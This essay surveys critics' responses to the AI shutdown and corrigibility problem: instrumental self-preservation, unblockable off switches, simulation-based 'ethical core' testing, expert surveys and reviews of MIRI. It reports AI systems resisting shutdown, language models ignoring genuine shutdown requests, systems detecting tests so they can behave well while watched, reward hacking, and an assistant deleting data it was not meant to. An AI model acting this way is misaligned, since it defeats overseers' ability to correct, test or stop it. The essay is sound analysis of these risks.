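Some critics doubted that an advanced AI system would have a goal to protect. In 2016, Weinbaum and Veitas criticised the assumption that such a system would be a rational agent. In 2017, Eric Drexler told Everitt and colleagues that an AGI need not be an agent that plans towards a goal. In his view, specialised tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, even though no part of it was an agent.

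Everitt and colleagues answered with a worry that Bostrom and the writer Gwern had raised. A tool becomes more useful as people hand it more tasks, so even if Drexler's safe tools are possible, competing organisations would find it hard to resist turning their tools into agents. A collection of tools might also behave like an agent even if no single tool did. The prediction about competition has held up fairly well, since developers have turned language models into agents that do software work.

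In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, distinguished intelligence from autonomy. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night, he said, have a lot of autonomy and little intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is intelligent but has little autonomy, because it only chooses its next move and cannot even decide to play another game. A computer virus isn't intelligent, but it is dangerous because it spreads by itself.

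AlphaGo does pursue a fixed objective, winning, but its only actions are moves on a board, so it can't affect its power supply. Soares and colleagues would have agreed that it poses no shutdown problem, because they thought the problem required both general intelligence and considerable autonomy. Etzioni's distinction therefore shows where the danger would come from, but not that people will withhold autonomy from intelligent machines.

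In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Thomas Dietterich (2015), a professor of computer science at Oregon State University, described four steps by which AI might improve itself without limit. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover structures that make hard computations easier, use them to design new computing devices and algorithms, and give these "offspring" the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich considered only the last step dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. The offspring resemble the subagents and successors in Soares and colleagues' fourth condition for corrigibility. Dietterich wanted people to limit what a system could give its offspring, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted the system itself to make them obey shutdown commands.

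Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In an essay Robohub reprinted as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that deep learning does not give a machine "intent" or any overarching goals. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around the furniture, and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt, but it does not know that people or houses exist. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need both an intention to do harm and a deep understanding of people.

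In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied to this kind of objection that the danger does not require malevolence or consciousness. It comes from running an optimisation process that is more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. The agent in "Corrigibility" has no ill will towards anyone. Resisting shutdown does not always require an understanding of people either, since simple simulated learners have disabled their off switches by trial and error. Brooks had a stronger argument about outwitting people, which does require a model of them. The Roomba and other robots of 2014 had no such model, but later machines might.

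### Self-preservation without an instinct

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who directed Facebook's AI research, gave the best-known version of the objection that machines have no reason to avoid shutdown. In a September 2015 email interview for Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said it was a common misconception that AI systems' emotions, if they have any, will be the same as human ones. He thought AI systems would most likely have emotions, since emotions come from basic drives and the anticipation of rewards, but he saw "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." He said people could give them altruism instead. He thought destructive drives would appear only if somebody built them in, and he did not see why anyone would.

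Russell answered in a 2016 *Scientific American* article that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This summarizes Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals.

LeCun and Russell disagree about what happens if designers do nothing. LeCun thought that a machine would not try to preserve itself unless somebody added a drive to do so, whereas on Russell's view a machine with almost any goal will have a reason to preserve itself unless somebody removes that reason. They do not contradict each other about instincts, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in the abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* that a built-in instinct is not what makes an agent preserve itself.

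Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant their game to test this dispute, because they thought the debate had relied largely on informal arguments and needed a formal decision problem. Their introduction cites LeCun's interview for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. It also cites comments on how hard it would be to switch off a misbehaving machine, from a June 2015 panel discussion at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. They suggested that switching off an advanced AI system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go.

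They made LeCun's claim slightly stronger than it was, since he had been talking about emotions and had not been asked about off switches. Extending his claim to off switches is natural, but the result goes against it, because a robot that is certain of its objective will bypass any human who might wrongly switch it off.

However, the game cannot settle the dispute, because it assumes a robot that maximises expected utility and foresees what the switch will do. A critic who doubts that real systems will be like that can accept every theorem and still doubt that they apply. Orseau and Armstrong's ideal learner also gives LeCun some support, because it leaves interruptions out of its plans. But they had to choose that design deliberately, which supports Russell's view of what happens by default.

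Even a goal-directed agent can have reason to change its own goals. Everitt and colleagues mention one that benefits from altering them so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. The instrumental argument describes a strong tendency, which an agent's circumstances can reverse.

### An off switch that the machine cannot block

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepted that a machine might try to preserve itself but thought people could easily stop it. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Bostrom's book, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2015. He wrote that any robot that might try to preserve itself should have an off switch it cannot block. He thought this was "very easily done" because people build the robots and can put a device inside, out of the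 robot's reach, that cuts the power or even sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. In his view, the robot probably could not find out how the device worked and certainly could not disable it.

He also recommended that conventional programs, whose behaviour people understand very well, should control anything with great physical power, such as the electricity grid or nuclear weapons. These systems already need protection from human saboteurs, and he thought protecting them from AI would not be very different.

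This confidence rested on Davis's doubt that great intelligence brings great power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but does not rule over mice. He was also unimpressed by speed, because if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long.

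Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which MIRI posted on 6 February 2015. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions that he had seen. On speed, he answered that saving time is exactly the advantage that matters, since scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He acknowledged that the need for physical equipment, such as a particle accelerator, might slow them down and make them easier to monitor.

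Bensinger said much less about the grenade, only that shutdown buttons and similar devices would have to be combined with solutions to corrigibility and to the problem of keeping a self-modifying AI stable. The reasons are in the 2015 paper. Davis's device stops a robot from blocking the signal, but not from persuading its operators never to send it. It also would not stop a copy of the robot's software on another computer.

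Soares and colleagues had a more basic objection, which would apply even if the device were perfect. They thought it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a machine more intelligent than its makers might get around limits they had thought were solid. Davis had assumed that the makers could be sure of their engineering.

The device still has some use. Carey later wanted a small shutdown module similar to what Davis described, but also wanted the system to have no incentive to remove it. A hardware switch also has the advantage of not depending on a correct theory of the machine's goals.

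Dietterich was similarly confident in ordinary engineering. Some people feared that a "devious" system would persuade its operators to give it more resources. He thought this made for great science fiction, but that in practice engineers limit the resources of new devices and algorithms every day. Engineers do this with devices that cannot persuade their operators, so his evidence comes from the kind of system that Soares and colleagues also considered easy to stop.

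### Whether an AI that understands morality will follow it

Another reason Davis thought the problem small was that he considered understanding ethics as people do to be one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom, by contrast, considered it extremely difficult to give a machine ethical goals. Davis argued that a machine that could manipulate people would need to know what they consider moral, because anyone who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage in dealing with others. He saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine that understood human morality to follow it.

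Davis suggested that the designers choose a group of admirable dead people and tell the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI could read their biographies, and they have to be dead so that it cannot change their preferences. Davis admitted that this would require an AI of great understanding, but pointed out that Bostrom's solutions did too. He offered the method only as a minimum standard, which would keep an AI from exterminating or enslaving people.

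If the method worked, operators would have much less need to correct an AI's goals. Bensinger objected that a machine can understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Soares and colleagues had made the same point about an agent that knows what its programmers intended. Some language models have since provided a modest example by confirming that a shutdown request was genuine and then failing to comply.

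Bensinger also described a timing problem. If programmers write Davis's rule before they have a capable AI, they must define what counts as a person's preference themselves, and they may get it wrong. If they wait and ask a capable AI to work out the definition, they need some reason to trust its answer. Davis had compared ethics with computer vision, another hard problem that he expected AI research to solve. But people can easily check whether a program is getting better at recognising objects, whereas they disagree about ethics, so progress there would be harder to check.

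Davis conceded that someone foolish or malicious might build a superintelligence that had no moral sense and controlled its own off switch. He did not object to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, a more drastic measure than anything in "Corrigibility", though he did not think they would affect research in the foreseeable future.

### The panel in Washington

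Most critics thought it was too early to act on the argument, whatever its merits. Several of them joined Soares and Russell on an ITIF panel on 30 June 2015. In its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, ITIF mentioned that year's films about dangerous machines and asked whether the sky was really falling.

In FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares said he was not asking anyone to stop AI research. He objected that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went each year into making AI more capable, and very little into making it conform to humanity's goals. Russell compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, where the harm becomes irreversible past a certain point. He wanted researchers to think about the risks while they could still change course.

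Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, accused some panellists of Luddism. He thought AI could help end problems such as world hunger, and that apocalyptic talk might prevent this. Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted the premise. She thought computers could become very good at single tasks such as chess, but she did not see the integration of abilities such as language and planning "within the future". She also said that every new technology, even a hair dryer, has its dangers.

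Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, partly sided with Soares and Russell. He said researchers could not be left to handle the matter alone: "We are an arrogant crew." He wanted them to work with policymakers, and suggested that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of their technology.

The panellists disagreed less than the title suggests. In ITIF's summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Veloso calls for more research funding to build protections into AI, and Atkinson agrees that work on safety precautions should already be happening. He worried that talk of doomsday would cut off research funding or cause a backlash. The panellists' estimates of when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally agreed that researchers should try to make machines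 perform as designed. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, lists both Veloso and Russell as Future of Life Institute grant holders.

Nobody on the panel opposed safety research itself. Atkinson objected to how people talked about the risks, and Veloso to the forecasts. Neither position counts directly against "Corrigibility", a technical paper with no forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. But someone who shared Veloso's expectations would have had little reason to work on corrigibility.

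### Overpopulation on Mars

In his 2017 lecture, Etzioni reported the view of Andrew Ng of Stanford that working to prevent AI from turning evil is like disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. This is the objection about timing, that the danger is remote and preparing for it now gets in the way of useful work.

Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars depends on whether people will be able to deal with the problem when it arrives. Settlers on Mars would notice the crowding and could respond then. Soares and colleagues wanted to begin early because they feared that the first machine able to resist correction would also be able to hide its faults. If there were a clear warning first, Ng's advice to wait would be much more reasonable.

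Etzioni thought the risk to humanity was decades away, if not centuries. In Scientific American's *AI Is not out to Get Us* (2016), he agreed that AI might conceivably doom humanity on a thousand-year horizon. But he did not want that discussion to distract people from jobs, weapons and discrimination in decisions such as who gets a loan. To address these problems, he proposed AI "guardians", programs that would monitor other programs and check that they obeyed the law.

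That year Etzioni had also asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Most chose "more than 25 years", which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had asked only about dates. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", but he certainly thought there was a threat. They argued that the same reasoning would imply that people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

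They also rejected the complaint that people who worry about AI overlook its benefits, since a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not overlooking cheap electricity. As a warning against confident forecasts, they recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. This example shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not that this happens often.

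In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that time would tell on their remaining differences.

Brooks was the most dismissive. In his 2014 essay, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, and "an immense waste of time". He thought researchers might, with spectacular luck, build an AI with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. He cited a study by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than other people. Both groups tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. That is a fair reading, but it also undermines his own estimate of centuries.

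Brooks gave a better argument a year later in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He wrote that when people see a machine perform one task well, they assume it has the general ability a person would need for that task. But a program that correctly labels a photograph of a baby holding a toy may give the same label to a collage of baby parts, and a program that wins at chess cannot explain its moves or teach the game. He compared fearing runaway AI on this evidence to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives.

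These arguments described the systems of the time reasonably well, but their forecasts proved wrong. Etzioni said in 2016 that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. Language models now do this routinely, and they combine language with planning, which Veloso had not expected. These errors weaken the case for waiting but do not affect Davis's argument, which concerned engineering and would apply to a powerful machine at any date.

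A stronger objection to early research would be that nobody in 2015 could know whether its models would fit the systems people eventually built. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could only guess at the technology and structure of a future AGI. The 2015 formulation has at least remained in use. Nayebi (2026) restated its five conditions at an AAAI workshop in Singapore in January 2026. The Oxford philosopher Thornley presents the shutdown problem as an engineering problem that decision theorists can help with, though his version leaves out the condition about subagents.

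### A button that comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz, both at Tufts University, thought safety research was focused on the wrong moment, not that it was premature. *The "big red button" is too late* (2018) discusses Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible learners, Riedl's virtual world and the Berkeley off-switch game. Arnold and Scheutz granted, for the sake of argument, that all three worked as claimed.

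Arnold and Scheutz objected that somebody has to know when to press the button. They complained that this research largely left readers to imagine what a system might be doing to deserve an interruption. If operators wait until a system misbehaves, it may already have done a great deal of damage. To stop it beforehand, they need some way of seeing what it is about to do, and none of the three proposals provides one.

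They thought many harmful systems would never reach an obvious crisis. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, had designed cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. A shutdown button would not have helped anyone find or correct that flaw. A self-driving car might also "unlearn" how to recognise pedestrians waiting at a crossing, because recognising them makes it slow down. Until somebody stepped into the road, its owner might be pleased that it arrived sooner on average.

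Arnold and Scheutz proposed to test a system throughout its working life. Their "ethical core" is a layer of software that runs underneath the AI system, where the system can neither see nor change it. A test has four steps:

1. At intervals, the core sets up a simulation that matches what the system's sensors are reporting.
2. It copies the system and connects the copy to the simulation, while the original carries on working.
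3. The simulation presents the copy with an ethically difficult situation for which the core already has an acceptable response.
4. If the copy responds acceptably, the core deletes it. If not, the core stops the original too, and a simple backup program brings the machine to a safe state.

One of their examples is a robot that searches for wounded people after an earthquake and tries to report as many as possible. It might learn that it can raise its score by wounding healthy people and then reporting them. If the robot is tested regularly, a copy would probably do this to a simulated person first, and the core would shut the robot down.

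They would have preferred systems with explicit ethical principles, whose behaviour people could verify in advance, but they expected that most systems would not work that way. They proposed testing as a way to handle black boxes, systems whose inner workings the tester cannot examine. They acknowledged that a system might pass every test and still not be ethical.

A defender of "Corrigibility" can first answer that its shutdown button was only a toy model of correction in general. If a test shows that the rescue robot has learned to hurt people, the programmers have to change its goal or the way it learns, and they need a robot that lets them. Testing therefore doesn't remove the need for corrigibility.

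The ethical core also depends on a shutdown mechanism. It works because the AI system cannot control the layer underneath, however advanced or malicious the system may be. Soares and colleagues distrusted this arrangement, in which people restrain a system that may want to resist them. Arnold and Scheutz hid the button from the system but did not remove the incentive to avoid shutdown.

Secrecy also matters for the tests. Arnold and Scheutz recognised that a copy able to detect the simulation could behave well until the simulation ended, and so keep the original in operation. They thought this very unlikely, partly because a computer can easily generate an ethical problem together with its solution, but finding the solution from the problem alone is hard. This is a weak safeguard in their own example, because the rescue robot would only need to avoid hurting anyone whenever it suspected a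 test, which doesn't require solving a hard problem.

Arnold and Scheutz's central complaint is still valid. In the 2015 model, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the model does not explain how they discover that something is wrong. A corrigible agent would help by not deceiving them, but even an honest agent can have a fault that neither it nor its programmers have noticed. Arnold and Scheutz were willing to keep a button as one form of backup, so a designer could adopt both approaches.

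### Later statements by the critics

LeCun made a different argument when an interviewer raised the example of a harmful machine that had no human failings. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, the example is a hedge fund's program that maximises returns by buying up food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun answered that society has checks and balances, and that laws already restrain companies that only maximise profits, but he did not dispute that such a program might have that incentive. He said people would learn to build safe AI much as they had learned to build aeroplanes that don't crash.

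This answer relies on people being able to override the machine, and the comparison with companies assumes that they can, which is the point in dispute. Laws restrain a company because courts can fine it or close it down, but the shutdown problem concerns a machine that could prevent its own shutdown.

Etzioni came closer to the worry behind "Corrigibility". In his 2017 lecture, he said that every AI system ought to have an "impregnable" off switch, citing HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also imagined telling a digital assistant to use less space on his hard drive, and the assistant deleting a dataset that took years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal. He blamed this on machines' lack of common sense. Soares and colleagues wanted systems that people can correct because of the same kind of mistake, in which a machine satisfies the letter of a goal but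 defeats its purpose.

He said in the same lecture that people had written relatively little about how to prevent AI from harming us, and he turned first to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. By then, researchers at MIRI, Berkeley and DeepMind had published work on off switches. Etzioni wanted an impregnable off switch but did not explain how to build one.

Brooks has continued to doubt that AI is as capable as people think. He told the writer Martin Ford that nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect, so he was not afraid of superintelligence "anytime soon". More recently, in Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he called large language models masterful bullshitters, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for someone who, unlike a liar, need not think he knows the truth. That criticism is about reliability, and a model that is unreliable about the truth can still interfere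 with a shutdown.

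## Surveys of researchers and outside reviews of MIRI

LeCun, Etzioni and Brooks were prominent critics, but they did not necessarily speak for their field. The best evidence of what other researchers thought is a survey from May and June 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the most important in machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied. Most respondents worked at universities.

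### The question about Russell's argument

The survey did not ask about "Corrigibility", off switches or MIRI. Its closest question summarised an argument by Russell. The exact wording is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a page by the research project that helped run the survey. The summary opens by saying that the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". It then makes two claims:

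1. The machine's utility function may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system "will prefer to ensure its own continued existence" and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

The second claim is Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals, which underlies the shutdown problem, so the wording does include self-preservation. The summary ends by warning that a machine will often choose extreme values for anything its objective leaves out, and compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

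Seventy percent of respondents thought the argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance, including 31% who called the problem moderately important, 34% who called it very important, and 5% who ranked it among the most important in the field. Another 19% said it was not an important problem, and 11% said it was not a real one.

Respondents then rated how valuable it was to work on the problem at that time, compared with other problems in AI. Of these, 22% answered "much less valuable" and 41% "less valuable", while 28% thought it as valuable and about 8% thought it more valuable.

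The public sceptics who saw no real problem were therefore in a minority, but most of the field agreed with Ng and Etzioni that researchers had better things to do for now. The survey's forecasts fit this attitude, with respondents collectively giving an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. In Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows, a quarter of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. But timing may not have been everyone's reason, since a third of the machine-learning authors also thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI.

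AI Impacts went too far in concluding that machine-learning researchers broadly supported "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". One of those conclusions is that people should work on the problem early, but 63% of respondents thought such work less valuable than other research.

### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports replies from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

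| Opinion | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 70% |

Much of the change came before ChatGPT was released. The share of respondents who wanted safety research prioritized more had already reached 68% a few months earlier, in the summer of 2022. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions.

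Opinions about the value of working on Russell's problem changed less. Respondents in 2023 valued this work more highly than respondents had in 2016, but they still did not generally think it more valuable than work on other problems.

Two other results from 2023 suggest that many researchers had reservations about the argument. The survey listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only one the median respondent considered less likely than not. 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, though a researcher could hold that view and still consider Russell's problem very important.

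AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon".

### Non-response and wording

Nearly four in five of the authors contacted in 2016 did not reply, and those who cared about AI risk may have been more willing to. If those who thought Russell's problem important were twice as likely to reply as those who did not, the 70% among respondents would correspond to about 54% of all the authors contacted, still a majority. If those who thought the work less valuable were half as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 77% instead of 63%. A bias of this size would make the field look more sympathetic than it was, but would not reverse either result.

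Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by leaving the survey's topic out of the invitation and paying some of the respondents. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. On average, respondents had fewer citations (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues called these differences small, though by their own tests the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The survey therefore somewhat under-represents senior researchers, a group that included most of the public sceptics.

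The survey's wording is probably a larger problem. Respondents read an argument attributed to a famous textbook author, with no objection beside it, and three of the five possible answers began with "Yes". Slate Star Codex remarked that the survey had framed the argument in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". Small changes in wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave even odds of all tasks being automated within 45 years, but when asked about all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, they gave even odds within 122 years.

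The summary also combines several claims, so a researcher who worried about badly specified goals but agreed with LeCun about self-preservation could give only one answer to the whole argument. The survey therefore does not measure how many researchers accepted the premise behind the shutdown problem.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, shows that two of the survey's organisers, Katja Grace and John Salvatier, signed its closing message as members of MIRI. Respondents saw the message only after answering the main questions, so it is unlikely to have influenced those answers.

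Agreeing with Russell also doesn't imply endorsing MIRI's method, because the question describes a problem but not how to solve it. Russell himself believed the argument and chose a different approach from MIRI's. The survey defined AI safety research broadly, including policy research and work to make algorithms easier for people to interpret, so respondents could want much more of it without wanting any theorems about $U_N$ and $U_S$.

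### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy asked academics about MIRI's work directly when it was deciding on a grant in 2016. Open Philanthropy found the work unusually hard to assess, because it often fell outside any academic subfield and few people had the background to judge it. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with some preference for newer staff, and MIRI sent five:

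- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor
- an unpublished result on "logical induction"

"Corrigibility" was not among the five works, none of which concerned shutdown. Fallenstein and Kumar studied how a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar or identical to its own. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to prove. All five belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had separated this from "error-tolerant" design,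 which covers corrigibility.

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei also took part. The logical induction result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it.

The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers considered the total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

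The advisers also doubted that the research mattered much for safety. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its own judgment of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could have significant value.

MIRI told Open Philanthropy before the reviews that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the work. But the praise for Fallenstein and Kumar suggests that an outsider could recognise good work from MIRI without long discussions, at least when it was close to an established field.

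Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It credited MIRI with helping to publicise and clarify the problem of aligning AI with human values, and it thought its own assessment might be wrong. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest so far. A year later, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years.

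Open Philanthropy's reservations include a possible reason for MIRI's poor standing among academics. It believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", which had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It thought some were reluctant to work on the subject for fear of being associated with MIRI. The review gives no examples, but these problems would help explain why a researcher might accept Russell's version of an argument and ignore MIRI's.

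### Dewey's essay and the replies

For the review, Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. He published his own view the following year, in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017). He described this work as an attempt to give a complete, principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. As he understood it, MIRI argued that designers without such an account would make many mistakes, and that even minor mistakes in an advanced system could be catastrophic.

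Dewey agreed that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone fix a real AI system, and he expected early advanced systems not to fit MIRI's formalisms. He gave a mature version of the work about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other work on alignment, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives. He preferred instead to use human examples and feedback to train systems to reason as people do and to check with people when unsure.

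He also counted it against the work that it had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He thought MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style explained this only in part. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, which suggested that they understood what they were criticising.

His other reason was that a few prominent researchers strongly supported other parts of MIRI's research, including corrigibility. Researchers and students at Russell's centre in Berkeley were publishing papers on it, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had consistently found it more promising than highly reliable agent design. If academics had simply been prejudiced against MIRI, they should have ignored corrigibility too. The comparison is suggestive, but Russell's group knew MIRI's researchers personally, so its interest is weak evidence of how academics without such contacts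 would have reacted.

As a counterexample, Dewey cited MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was a significant step forward for philosophy even though it had won few advocates among professional philosophers. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for this, but he didn't explain the reception of highly reliable agent design the same way because he knew of no outside experts who had studied it seriously and been convinced.

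Soares replied that Dewey's summary of MIRI's case was decent, but revised its point about minor mistakes. He was worried about early design decisions that seem small but later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to an early-1970s choice about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws. He did not think an advanced system had to be free of bugs, and said a serious flaw would most likely just stop it from working.

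Other readers questioned the evidence about academic opinion. One, who had worked in AI for four years, thought the field's response to MIRI was not very informative because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". The small share of researchers who cited or taught "Corrigibility" may likewise reflect a lack of awareness of the paper rather than a rejection of it.

Another reader objected to the choice of advisers. All four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and two worked at OpenAI, which had also received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The reader then listed other people Open Philanthropy could have asked, including Armstrong, who co-wrote "Corrigibility".

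In the comments, Dewey wrote that he favoured "a corrigibility kind of approach", because trying to solve everything formally in advance might expose people to more risk. He was referring to the alternative he had recommended in the essay, which is closer to Berkeley's work than to the utility functions of the 2015 paper.
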